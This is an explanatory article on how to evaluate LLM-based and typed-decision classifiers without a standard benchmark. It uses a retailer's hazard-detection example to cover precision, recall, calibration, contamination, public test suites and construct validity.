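# How to evaluate LLM-based classifiers when no standard benchmark exists

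## What is an LLM-based classifier, and what do its scores mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. For example, it might mark an email as spam or not spam, or send a customer's message to one of twelve support teams. An LLM-based classifier uses a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose model trained on very large amounts of text. The model receives written descriptions of the categories each time it is called. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe several uses at the rental platform Airbnb, including detecting risky content and identifying why customers contact support.

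To build an older kind of text classifier, developers collect labelled examples, often thousands of them, and train a model whose final layer has one output for each category. They still did this with early language models such as ULMFiT and BERT, putting a small output layer, called a "classification head", on top of the pretrained model (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026, *Releasing the Inner Jev*). Brom (2026) points out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the weights of such a classifier fix how many classes there are and what they mean. If a company adds a thirteenth support team, somebody has to gather examples for it and train the model again. With an LLM-based classifier, somebody writes one more line of description. Because that takes no labelled examples, the company may have none to test with.

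### Three forms of classifier

The simplest LLM-based classifier is a generative model, one that writes text, prompted to name a category. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on one of the newer models, gives a real example. A customer complains that a third payout this week has bounced and that two contractors need their money by Friday. The prompt has four questions: which of four teams should handle the ticket (billing, technical, account or sales, each with a few words of explanation), whether the customer needs a reply today, how frustrated the customer is, and whether the customer is asking for a refund. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered in four short lines. The first named billing and added that billing handles payouts and payments.

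A person can read this easily, but software has to find the word "billing" in it, so developers often require a fixed format. *General Decision Models* (2026) instructs the model to return only a single JSON object (a structured text format that programs can read) with a probability for each option. The model generates these probabilities as it does any other text. Brom points out that ordinary language-model training doesn't require them to match how often the answers are right.

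Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. Airbnb did this with a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to catch content that breaks its policy on transparent pricing. Each request contains about 400 words of instructions and the content to check, and the model returns a single score. A hypothetical hazard detector of this kind might receive the message "The handle came off my kettle and boiling water ran over my hand" and return 0.94. Fine-tuning moves part of the category's definition back into the weights, which contain all of it in a conventional classifier. For tasks that change from week to week, Gibson and Elmalaha often prefer a large model with a good prompt.

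The typed decision model is the newest form. TypeSafe AI released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines it as a model that takes a "state" (the text or data to judge) and one or more questions, each with a finite list of possible answers. It returns a probability for every answer and writes no text. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* lists three types of question: Choice picks from a list, Score places the input on an ordered scale, and Noul gives the probability that a statement is true.

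Jevals also gave Jev the payout ticket, with the same questions in typed form. Jev returned 0.97 for billing, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply today, and 0.07 that the message asked for a refund. It gave 0.66 to "Frustrated", one of the four levels of frustration. Jev took 0.45 seconds to answer, compared with 1.38 seconds for Gemini.

Other developers soon offered the same kind of model. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*, reports that Microsoft entered the market in October. The open-weight models in *Beveridge* (2026) accept up to 300 options per question. Jev can pick the wrong team from the list and give it a score of 0.97. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the narrow sense that it cannot name a team missing from the list.

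TypeSafe has not published how Jev arrives at its probabilities. Geuter and colleagues built an open counterpart and worked through an example. A customer reports a double charge on an order and wants the money back. The program letters the three options (A for billing, B for technical, C for refund), and the language model gives each letter a raw score as the possible next word. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

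$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score of option $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, a constant that developers fit afterwards on other data to reduce overconfidence. In the example, the raw scores are 26.41 for billing, 19.65 for technical and 23.77 for refund. Without a correction ($T = 1$), the probability of billing is 0.933. With the fitted value of 1.52, the probabilities are 0.842 for billing, 0.148 for refund and 0.010 for technical. Changing $T$ changes every probability but not which option ranks first. This matters when software acts only on answers above a threshold such as 0.9, which billing passes without the correction but not with it.

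The three forms are closely related. Geuter and colleagues read answers from an ordinary open model in this way, with no extra training beyond the temperature fit. It scored 79.6 on their own test of accuracy and calibration, compared with 80.1 for Jev, and fine-tuning raised its score to 89.0. Tang and Zheng audited the first 28 papers on typed decision models and found no evidence that typed output in itself makes answers more accurate than the option probabilities of a comparable language model. The form determines whether the caller gets a word or a number, and much of the cost and speed, but accuracy has to be measured separately.

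### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a retailer receives 100,000 customer messages a month, and 2% of them report a real product safety hazard, such as a swollen battery or a kettle that comes apart. An LLM-based classifier flags messages for the safety team. It flags 90% of the true hazards and, by mistake, 5% of everything else. A table of this kind, which sets the truth against the classifier's answers, is called a confusion matrix:

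| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 1,800 caught | 200 missed | 2,000 |
| No hazard | 4,900 false alarms | 93,100 correct dismissals | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, which here is (1,800 + 93,100) / 100,000, or 94.9%. A program that never flags anything would miss every hazard but still score higher, at 98%, because it would be right about all 98,000 harmless messages.

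Recall and precision measure how well the classifier handles the rare category. Recall is the share of true hazards that the classifier flags, 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true hazards, 1,800 of 6,700, or about 27%, so the safety team opens nearly four messages for each real hazard. The false-positive rate is only 5%, because it divides the 4,900 false alarms by the 98,000 harmless messages. Precision is low despite the low false-positive rate because prevalence, the share of messages that truly report a hazard, is low. If prevalence changes, precision changes too.

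F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \cdot 1{,}800}{2 \cdot 1{,}800 + 4{,}900 + 200} \approx 0.41$$

F1 leaves out correct dismissals, and the program that never flags anything now scores zero. But F1 also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At the retailer, a false alarm takes a minute to read, while a miss may leave somebody with a burnt hand. Airbnb is more concerned about false positives, because they block legitimate content. On Airbnb's task, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of 0.88. Gibson and Elmalaha still object to that balance between precision and recall, because it favours recall where they need precision.

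If a model returns only a verdict, developers have to rewrite the prompt to change that balance. If it returns a probability, they can move the threshold, the probability above which software acts on the answer. For example, if the retailer raised its threshold, the classifier could catch 1,600 hazards and raise 980 false alarms. Precision would rise to 62%, accuracy to 98.6% and F1 to 0.70, but the classifier would miss 400 hazards a month instead of 200.

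The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between models. Most of the proprietary models in Airbnb's test return only a verdict, so Gibson and Elmalaha could compute just one F1 for each. For models that return a score, they tried a range of thresholds and reported the best F1. Fine-tuning raised the best F1 of Airbnb's small model from 0.563 to 0.902. Picking the threshold after the results are known gives the models that return scores a slight advantage. This probably has little effect on the comparison, since Gibson and Elmalaha found that plain accuracy ranks the models in nearly the same order.

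Developers who set a threshold should check which number it applies to. For a Choice question, Jev returns a "confidence" along with the probabilities. According to Brom, this confidence equals $(k\,p_{\max} - 1)/(k - 1)$, where $k$ is the number of options and $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability. With two options, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a highest probability of 0.95.

A threshold is easiest to choose when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the answers are right. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the page of a conference talk, TypeSafe aims for answers with a probability of 80% to be correct about 80% of the time. If that holds, a threshold controls the error rate of the automated decisions, according to *Beveridge*. Brom cautions that calibration describes groups of answers, so the safety team can use a 0.94 on the kettle message to know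 what to expect from many messages with that score, but not to tell whether this one is a hazard.

### Agreement, correctness and future cases

Filling in the confusion matrix requires knowing which 2,000 messages report a hazard, and no retailer reads 100,000 messages a month to find out. Evaluators instead collect a smaller number of examples, record an answer for each, run the classifier on them and count the right and wrong answers. The collection is a test set, and each recorded answer is a reference label, which is treated as correct in the scoring even if it is wrong. The label is usually a single category, though *System1-Arena* (2026) also uses a distribution over the options when the data source provides one. A benchmark is a test set and scoring rule that many groups share, so outsiders can compare their results. Nobody maintains a benchmark of hazard reports to this retailer,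 so its staff have to assemble an ad hoc test set, one made for their own task.

If the classifier scores 94.9% on that set, it agrees with the reference labels on 94.9% of the messages. Some of those labels may be wrong. If a hurried employee filed the kettle message under ordinary complaints and the classifier correctly flags it, the scoring counts a false alarm. If the classifier makes the same mistake as the employee, the scoring counts a success. The share of test messages that the classifier truly gets right can therefore be higher or lower than 94.9%. The safety team needs to know how often the classifier will be right on future messages, which the test doesn't measure directly. Next month's messages may concern electric scooters, which the retailer did not sell when its staff collected the examples.

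Existing evaluations differ in how well they measure correctness and how closely their examples resemble future cases. According to Tang and Zheng, TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks and compares Jev with the average answer of two leading language models, which measures only agreement with other models. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) uses a program that generates support tickets from templates and computes the right answer from the attributes it put in, such as whether a ticket satisfies a stated rule for escalation. The labels are therefore correct by construction, and agreement with them is the same as correctness. However, real customers do not write from templates, so a good result on these tickets is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on next month's. Airbnb's 10,000 evaluation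 examples are much closer to future cases because they come from a task that its classifier performs in production, but the right answers depend on subtle distinctions of policy and cannot be computed from a formula.

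## Why did use of these classifiers run ahead of their testing?

TypeSafe AI opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word*, reports that within 24 hours Jev had reached 13% of the paid teams at Vercel, a web-hosting company whose gateway lets developers call models from many vendors. No model had spread faster in the gateway's history. This is better evidence that teams were curious about Jev than that they relied on it, because a team that tried it for ten minutes may count as much as one that used it for a support queue.

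Those teams knew little about how often Jev was right, since TypeSafe had published no results on public benchmarks. Almeida lists speed, price and the absence of badly formed answers among the claims readers can easily verify, and a developer can check all three with a few calls. To check accuracy, the developer also needs cases with known correct answers.

Two days after the launch, a developer complained in a blog post that people were "wiring it into decisions without evaluating it". The post, backnotprop (2026), *Jev is the 🐠 at the poker table*, describes a test in which a program called a solver worked out the correct play for one poker situation, with the first three shared cards fixed. In one hand, Jev held a straight, and the input listed the opponent's cards, which made a winning flush. In all five runs, Jev's output was that it was ahead, and it bet everything it had. One poker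 hand is no evidence of how Jev handles customer messages. The solver needed only eight minutes to produce the right answers for every hand and every later decision in that situation, but no such program exists for most of the categories that companies care about.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

A benchmark needs fixed categories, but users of an LLM-based classifier define their own when they call it, so nobody can publish a benchmark for those categories in advance. The retailer that wants to find product safety hazards has to decide whether to count an allergic reaction, a missing warning label, or a cable that a customer nearly tripped over. Another retailer may decide differently, and then the same message has a different right answer.

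Even if two companies wanted to detect the same category, they could rarely share examples of it, because customer messages contain names, addresses and descriptions of injuries. Airbnb limits even its own use of such data, so Gibson and Elmalaha trained their classifier on de-identified examples from users who had not opted out of AI training.

Labelling also takes far longer than writing a prompt and costs far more than running the model. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent Jev 346,009 requests, averaging 630 tokens (word pieces) each, and paid $9.15. At that rate, the retailer could classify a month's 100,000 messages for less than three dollars. To build a test set with 200 true hazards at a prevalence of 2%, its staff would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen messages. That would take 56 hours at 20 seconds a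 message, or nearly three working weeks in total if a second person also read everything to catch mistakes.

Developers of older classifiers had to label examples to train them, and they could keep some back as a test. A retailer can set up an LLM-based classifier in a morning without labeling any messages, so it may start using the classifier with nothing to test it on.

### Saturated and possibly contaminated datasets

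Many of the familiar public datasets, which come already labelled, no longer separate one good model from another. On IMDB, a set of film reviews to sort into positive and negative, Deußer and colleagues measured 96.5% accuracy for both Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. The much smaller Gemma-4-E4B scored 95.6%. Jev also scored 98.8% on the school science questions of ARC and 95.5% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage.

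When nearly every system scores full marks on a test, a weaker model can appear to equal a stronger one. Tang and Zheng found several papers that reported Jev to be as good as leading language models on tests like this, with scores such as 63 out of 63 contract checks. On harder tests, Jev trailed GPT-6 Astra by 14.6 points on JudgeBench, where a model picks the better of two responses, and by 19.8 points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a similar test.

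A high score on an old public dataset may also come from contamination. Deußer and colleagues found a suspicious case in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They expected calculation-heavy subjects to be among Jev's worst, because TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses and Jev writes out no intermediate steps. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam collection, Jev did score lower on those subjects (81.4%) than on the others (84.9%). On MMLU, it scored higher on them (94.3%) than on the rest (91.3%). Both open models scored clearly lower on the same MMLU subjects than on the others. Qwen, for instance, scored 74.7% on them and 83.0% on the rest.

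Deußer and colleagues then ran two probes for memorization. First they moved every answer option to a different letter. A model that had memorized "question 12, answer C" would have failed, but Jev's accuracy stayed at 94.3%. Next they withheld the question and showed only the subject and the four options. Accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so Jev was not recognizing the right answer from the options alone. Neither probe can detect memorized pairs of question and answer. Detecting those would require changing the numbers in the questions and checking whether Jev still solves them, which they leave to future work. They consider exposure to MMLU in training the most plausible explanation.

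Constantin reports that TypeSafe trains Jev entirely on synthetic data it generates itself. That doesn't rule out contamination, because a language model that has seen MMLU can reproduce its questions when generating training data. Without access to the data, outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

### The first 28 papers

Researchers did start testing at once. Tang and Zheng searched a preprint server on 24 and 25 September and found 28 papers on typed decision models, all posted from 19 to 24 September. Of these, 22 evaluated Jev, five built or tested alternatives to it, and one studied public software projects that use it. Tang and Zheng recorded what each paper compared, measured and reported, with help from language-model tools. A second pass, made without reference to the first, checked the numbers against the papers and found two factual errors, which they corrected.

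They drew up a 14-item checklist for future evaluations based on the weaknesses they found. They could score nine of the items reliably, and for each they counted only the papers to which it applied.

Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 15 gave confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results. The other 12 gave neither, so readers could not tell whether a difference was larger than chance would produce. One of them compared a security tool with and without Jev on 13 scenarios, running each version once. The tool succeeded in nine scenarios with Jev and ten without, a difference that a second run could easily reverse.

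Only 5 of 26 papers included the checklist's label-probability baseline, and one more was unclear. For this baseline, researchers read off the probabilities an ordinary language model assigns to the options, as Geuter and colleagues did with the double-charge ticket. Most of the papers instead compared Jev with language models that wrote their answers out. If Jev wins such a comparison, the reader can't tell whether the reason is a better underlying model or the different way of reading the answer.

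Only one of the 27 papers tested whether a classifier's answers change when the options get new names but keep their definitions. This matters to anyone who writes their own categories, since one employee of a retailer might call an option "hazard" and another "safety issue". More papers tested repeatability, with 17 of 26 checking whether individual decisions stayed the same when a request was repeated, reordered or reworded.

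At least seven papers relied partly on synthetic data. In one of them, an AI agent had written both the texts and the labels.

These counts describe papers written in nine days at most. Tang and Zheng, who did not audit the first papers on any other new model, warn against treating the faults as peculiar to this kind of model. The counts also leave out companies that tested Jev privately on their own data before using it. But they show that a team choosing a classifier in late September would have found plenty of published numbers, many without an error margin.

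### Public test suites

Larger public suites followed within weeks. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class decision models* (2026) presents the earliest, JevBench, which had scored 21 systems by 20 September. Deußer and colleagues assembled 37 existing datasets. *General Decision Models* introduces JEVal, for which two human experts inspected the source datasets and kept only those with manually verified answers. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) extends the approach to images.

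| Suite | Items | Source of reference labels | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| JevBench 1.2 (Benchmark Heaven) | 534 decisions, 220 of them hard | Benchmark Heaven's own test | A composite of intelligence, calibration, speed and cost |
| Deußer and colleagues | 346,009 requests from 37 public datasets | The original datasets | Each dataset's usual metric, calibration, accuracy on the most confident answers |
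| JEVal (*General Decision Models*) | 11,257 questions from 36 datasets, in English and Chinese | The original datasets, after manual verification | Accuracy, calibration, response time |
| *OmniDecisionBench* | 192,975 records from 45 image datasets | The original datasets | Accuracy and calibration |

Three of the four reuse labels from older datasets and can inherit their faults. One of Deußer and colleagues' datasets, Emotion, is labeled by the hashtags people attached to their posts. Jev, Qwen and Gemma all scored only 56% to 59% on it, probably in large part because the labels are noisy.

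JevBench differs most from the others because it includes price and speed in its ranking. Each system gets four scores from 0 to 100, and the final score is their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Jev ranked first with a final score of 75.4, based on 90.4 for intelligence, 82.7 for calibration, 83.3 for speed and 52.0 for cost. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest intelligence score, 96.8, but came eleventh because of its price.

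Benchmark Heaven's official ranking would mislead the retailer because it gives cost as much weight as intelligence, though visitors to the site can change the weights. At the prices listed there, 100,000 decisions cost about $4 with Jev and $24 with Luna. A company that wants to prevent burnt hands would readily pay another $20 a month for a more accurate classifier. A service called classifier.dev even scored 84.8 with Jev itself as the underlying model, mainly because its subscription costs less per decision. Benchmark Heaven shows that result outside the ranking.

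The suites that compare the same models partly agree. Jev scored higher than Qwen3.8-27B on 27 of Deußer and colleagues' 37 datasets. On JEVal, Jev scored 78.4%, compared with 73.8% for Qwen answering directly and 79.5% for Qwen writing out its reasoning first. On image tasks, a newer version of Jev scored five points higher than Qwen at picking from a list of options but 13 points lower at drawing a box around a described object.

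### Is there a standard yet?

JevBench came close to being a standard benchmark among developers of open decision models. Geuter and colleagues note that few of these developers report results on any other benchmark. But Benchmark Heaven has released only 231 of JevBench's questions. *Dyad* (2026), which presents another open decision model, uses these public questions and counts 48 as easy, 72 as standard and 111 as hard. Geuter and colleagues thought 231 questions were too few to compare models reliably, so they wrote 2,352 more modelled on JevBench. The new set ranked 14 public models in nearly the same order as the original, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order.

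The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, now comes closer to being a standard benchmark. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026), a paper on simulating people's economic choices, uses the index to judge which decision models are at the frontier. But the index did not fully cover the paper's ten models. Two had no score, Mammoth's score came from its own developers, and the paper used version 1.14's score for Jev 1.13.

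The index itself keeps changing. On 8 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 2, which dropped a moderation test called WildGuardTest because it was saturated and added one based on TypeSafe's own benchmark of judgements about workplace documents. The share of the index built on private data rose from 25% to 45%, partly to make it harder to game. The scoring rule also changed. If a model gives its chosen answer the probability $p$, and $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the question earns

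$$50\,\bigl(1 + c - (p - c)^2\bigr)$$

points. A right answer at a probability of 0.9 earns 99.5 and a wrong one 9.5. At 0.5 the figures are 87.5 and 37.5, so a model loses less by being wrong when it was unsure. The rule can decide who wins. GLiDE v1.2 led Drex Max v1.1 on the accuracy measures by 60 to 58, but Drex Max came out slightly ahead on the index.

The unit of scoring matters as much. The largest component of the index has 15 questions about each document, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. Drex Max passed 63% of documents and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 92%, although they answered nearly the same share of individual questions correctly (97% and 99%). Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 2.1, so anyone quoting a Decision Index score has to give the version.

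These suites have not closed the gap, but they are a sound way to choose which three or four models to try first. They contain hundreds of thousands of labelled questions on tasks such as spam detection, content moderation and the routing of customer requests, and their rankings of models roughly agree. A model that does well on all of them will probably do well on hazard reports too.

The retailer, however, needs to know how many hazards its classifier will miss, and it can't learn that from a suite. Jev's results vary widely even between tasks that seem similar. Deußer and colleagues measured 89.5% on one dataset of customer requests to sort by intent and 79.7% on another. In a small test of detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model, Jev raised no false alarms but flagged only half of the attacks. Its F1 was 0.20 on German consumer contracts,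 where the rare category was legally void clauses. The retailer couldn't tell from an average over all these tasks whether to expect a recall of 90% or 50%.

Rankings don't always carry over from one set of benchmarks to another either. According to Smith, Microsoft announced that its Decision-1 model had the highest accuracy across 36 benchmarks, with nearly 150,000 questions that it had kept out of training. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates* lists scores from the independent index, where Decision-1 has 54 points and Jev has 57. *TypedBench* (2026) recommends using items whose labels a model cannot have memorized instead of publicly available datasets. That would deal with contamination, but the retailer would still have no hazard reports to test on.

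### Airbnb's private test

A company with enough labelled data can test on its own task instead. Airbnb did so in November 2026 with the classifier that screens content for violations of its pricing transparency policy. Gibson and Elmalaha kept 10,000 examples out of training and weighted some more heavily than others in the score. They then compared Airbnb's fine-tuned model with models that anyone can download or rent.

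The test could measure things that no public suite covers, such as whether a model was fast enough for Airbnb, which has to return a score within 200 milliseconds because the check runs before content goes online. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had an F1 of 0.88, typically took about 900 milliseconds. The small fine-tuned model, whose F1 had risen from 0.563 to 0.902, took 35 milliseconds and cost about a hundredth as much to run at Airbnb's volume. Gibson and Elmalaha also tried a longer prompt of 2,700 words, with worked examples and common false alarms. It added one to three points for the proprietary language models, which brought them roughly level with the fine-tuned model, but it made them even slower and more expensive.

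Public rankings would have helped somewhat here. Jev, which was near the top of several of them, was the most accurate ready-made model that answered in under 100 milliseconds. But nobody would have found the winner on a leaderboard, because it was a model that performed poorly on this task until Airbnb fine-tuned it on hundreds of thousands of the company's own examples.

Outsiders have to take the result largely on trust. They can't read the 10,000 examples to see whether they agree with the labels, or test newer models on them. They also can't measure how much the fine-tuned model benefits from having learned Airbnb's labelling habits. If the same reviewers labelled the training and test examples and consistently misread one clause of the policy, the fine-tuned model would have learned the misreading and scored higher on those examples than a general model that read the clause correctly.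 Deußer and colleagues, by contrast, published every response they received, so anyone can recompute their figures.

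## What makes a test set a valid measure of the task?

If the retailer's staff collect 300 customer messages, label them and run the hazard classifier on them, they will get a score no matter which messages they chose. The score is useful only if a classifier that does well on these 300 messages is also good at finding hazards. Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of intelligence and depression, and researchers who evaluate language models have adopted much of their vocabulary.

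### Construct validity and its kinds

From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. According to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the committee had to distinguish four types of validity. Predictive and concurrent validity compare the test with an independent measurement. For example, to predict how well applicants will do a job, an investigator gives them the test, measures their performance separately and computes the correlation. Content validity concerns whether the questions cover the subject. Construct validity, the committee's chief innovation, is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. It matters most for properties such as depression, which no instrument can measure directly.

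Physical inspection can only partly verify the label "reports a product safety hazard". An engineer can open a returned kettle and find the fault, but most customers never send the kettle back, and inspection can't determine whether a cable that somebody nearly tripped over counts as a hazard.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates content validity with the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire from the 1960s. The questionnaire covered six of the nine criteria that psychiatrists later used for diagnosis, covered changes in sleep and eating only partly, and left out agitation. The retailer can check its test set the same way, by listing the dangers its products pose (burns, shocks, choking, furniture that tips over) and counting the messages about each. A set collected in the week of a kettle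 recall might contain forty messages about kettles and none about cots.

Convergent validity means that different measures of the same property agree. If one classifier beats another on the 300 messages, it should also do so on a set that a colleague assembled separately, say from injury claims. Discriminant validity means that the test doesn't track some other property. Customers who have burnt a hand tend to be angry, so a classifier that only detected anger might score well. To rule this out, the set needs calm hazard reports ("just to let you know, the plug gets quite warm") and furious complaints about late parcels.

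The safety team cares most about predictive validity, which here means that January's score predicts the share of hazards the classifier will catch in February. Alaa and colleagues ran a similar check on MedQA, a test of US medical licensing questions. They matched each question to ten hospital cases in which the doctor's notes recorded the question's correct answer, a drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly but only 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 ranked sixth of seven models on the exam, with 54%, but first on the cases, with 48%. Even on cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, GPT-4 was right only 29% of the time.

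These models are old, and the comparison is rough because the real cases came without answer options, GPT-4 often gave no answer to them, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common. Still, a hospital that chose its model by exam score would have chosen badly. Part of the reason may be that exam questions contain only the details needed for the answer, while hospital notes contain much more. Staff who invent their own hazard messages are likely to leave out unrelated details too, whereas a real customer may mention the hot plug between a complaint about the courier and a question about a voucher.

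Following Samuel Messick, psychologists later came to see these kinds of validity as different evidence on one question, whether a particular interpretation of the score is justified. On this view, the validity of the 300 messages depends on what the score is taken to show. They may be good evidence that the classifier recognizes burns but poor evidence that it recognizes hazards in general.

### Can validity be calculated?

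Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to estimate convergent and discriminant validity from data. The data were the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes detecting sarcasm, working out dates and tracking shuffled objects. Kearns began with a standard model from psychology:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists one language model's scores on the 19 tasks, $f$ lists its levels of a few hidden abilities, $L$ gives how strongly each task depends on each ability, and $e$ is the error specific to each task. Two tasks that measure the same ability should both depend on it strongly (convergent validity), and unrelated tasks should depend on it less (discriminant validity).

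Discriminant validity was poor. A single ability accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and it tended to rise with the model's parameter count. Tasks as different as sarcasm and dates were therefore largely measuring model size.

Kearns then added model size to the equations and replaced the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one. The share of the largest ability fell to 41%, probably mostly because of the S-shaped curve, since a version with the curve but without model size produced almost the same split. The new model also predicted scores on a task left out of the fitting with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 against 1.47), but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.64).

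So there is no established way to compute a validity score yet, and a retailer with four candidate classifiers has far too little data to develop one. The result about model size is still a useful warning. If the hazard test ranks the candidates exactly as the public suites do, it may mostly be measuring their general strength rather than how well they handle hazards.

### From the concept to the score

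The retailer has to argue for validity step by step, because an error at any step affects the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a chain from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and finally a claim. For a home-made test set, the chain runs from the concept to a written definition, then to the sampled messages, their labels and the metric.

Suppose a classifier is meant to find messages about products that could injure somebody, but an employee defines the category as "the customer says that a product is dangerous". A customer with a swollen battery may write only that the back of the phone no longer closes. Another, whose parcel is three weeks late, may write that it is dangerous to order from this shop. Labels based on this definition would include the late parcel and miss the battery, so a classifier that correctly identifies dangerous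 products would be marked wrong on both messages. A better definition would be "the message describes a product in a condition that could injure somebody, whether or not the customer mentions danger".

A test set can overstate recall if its examples are chosen by the words customers use. Because hazards are rare, evaluators may look for them by searching for "burn", "fire", "shock" and "dangerous". Suppose 1,200 of the month's 2,000 hazard reports contain one of these words. The classifier catches 98% of those and 78% of the other 800, for a total of 1,800, which is the 90% recall in the running example. On a test set built by keyword search, its recall would be 98%. Even if every label in that set were correct, the safety team would expect 40 missed hazards a month instead of 200.

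A test set may not measure the task if staff take its labels from old records. If "hazard" means that an employee once forwarded the message to the safety team, the test measures how well the classifier imitates past forwarding. Hazards that nobody had time to forward would be labeled as non-hazards.

Even with good labels, the metric may measure the wrong thing. The safety team needs to hear about each dangerous product at least once. Recall is calculated over messages, so a kettle that 50 customers report counts 50 times as much as a cot that one customer reports. A classifier could reach 90% recall and miss the cot and every other product with only one complaint. The staff could also measure the share of dangerous products for which the classifier flags at least one message.

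The final claim can also be too broad. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for problems of that kind, but they are less satisfied with it as a measure of logical reasoning. Similarly, 90% recall on messages doesn't mean that the retailer hears about 90% of its dangerous products, since many customers throw them away without writing.

### How carefully do researchers build benchmarks?

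Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks to find out what makes a test set a valid measure of its task. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection and answered a fixed list of questions about each benchmark. On the 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages that follow are approximate.

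The screening step itself used an LLM-based classifier evaluated on an ad hoc test set. Bean and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's labels with human labels on 50 articles and found an F1 of 84%. Because they used the model only to exclude articles, its recall mattered most, and F1 alone doesn't show how many suitable articles it wrongly excluded. They acknowledge that it may have systematically missed some.

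Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts with no agreed meaning, such as harmlessness. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Convenience sampling, or taking whatever items are easily available, was the source of all the items in 12.3% of the benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

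The review ends with eight recommendations. Researchers should define the phenomenon precisely, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, sample items that represent the task, and explain the limits of any dataset they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the score measures the phenomenon. To show why sampling matters, Bean and colleagues point to AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a model's score on the exam would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

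Some of this is easier for the retailer than for academics. It owns the messages it wants to make claims about and can sample from them directly, and messages that were never public are unlikely to be in a model's training data. An error analysis takes an afternoon. Staff can read the missed hazards to check whether the classifier failed to identify the danger, which is what the test should measure. If half of the "misses" are answers such as "Yes, probably a hazard", which the scoring program could not match to a category, the test is partly measuring the output format.

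### Labels that follow from a rule

One way to ensure that labels match the definition is to compute them. *TypedBench* does this with seven generators, programs that write support tickets, emails, log entries and other inputs from templates. Each template has tags for the relevant facts, such as whether the customer has money at stake. The program fills in names, dates and typing errors, then computes the label by applying the rule stated in the question to the tags.

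The rule for a support ticket's priority starts with urgency, which is 0 for a question, 1 for a request for action, and 2 if the customer is locked out or has money at stake. It adds 1 if the customer is angry and 1 if they are on the gold or enterprise tier, for a maximum of 4. In one ticket, an enterprise customer who can still log in asks for a new email address on the account and then demands escalation "NOW". The ticket gets 1 for the request, 1 for anger and 1 for the tier, so its priority is 3. Jev got 87% of these priorities right (the median over several wordings of the rule) and the open-weight model Kev-9B got 57%. Always choosing the most common level would give 34%.

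A computed label is reliable only if the rule behind it is. To check the rules for gaps, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.1 answer samples of the questions. Its answers matched every label from the generators for tickets and phishing emails and from three others. For requests that might be harmful, they matched 320 of 330 labels. All ten disagreements came from three templates for which the rule did not settle the answer. One of these templates was a role-play request about picking locks, and the rule's list of harms does not mention lock picking. The retailer would have the same problem with the cable that a customer nearly tripped over.

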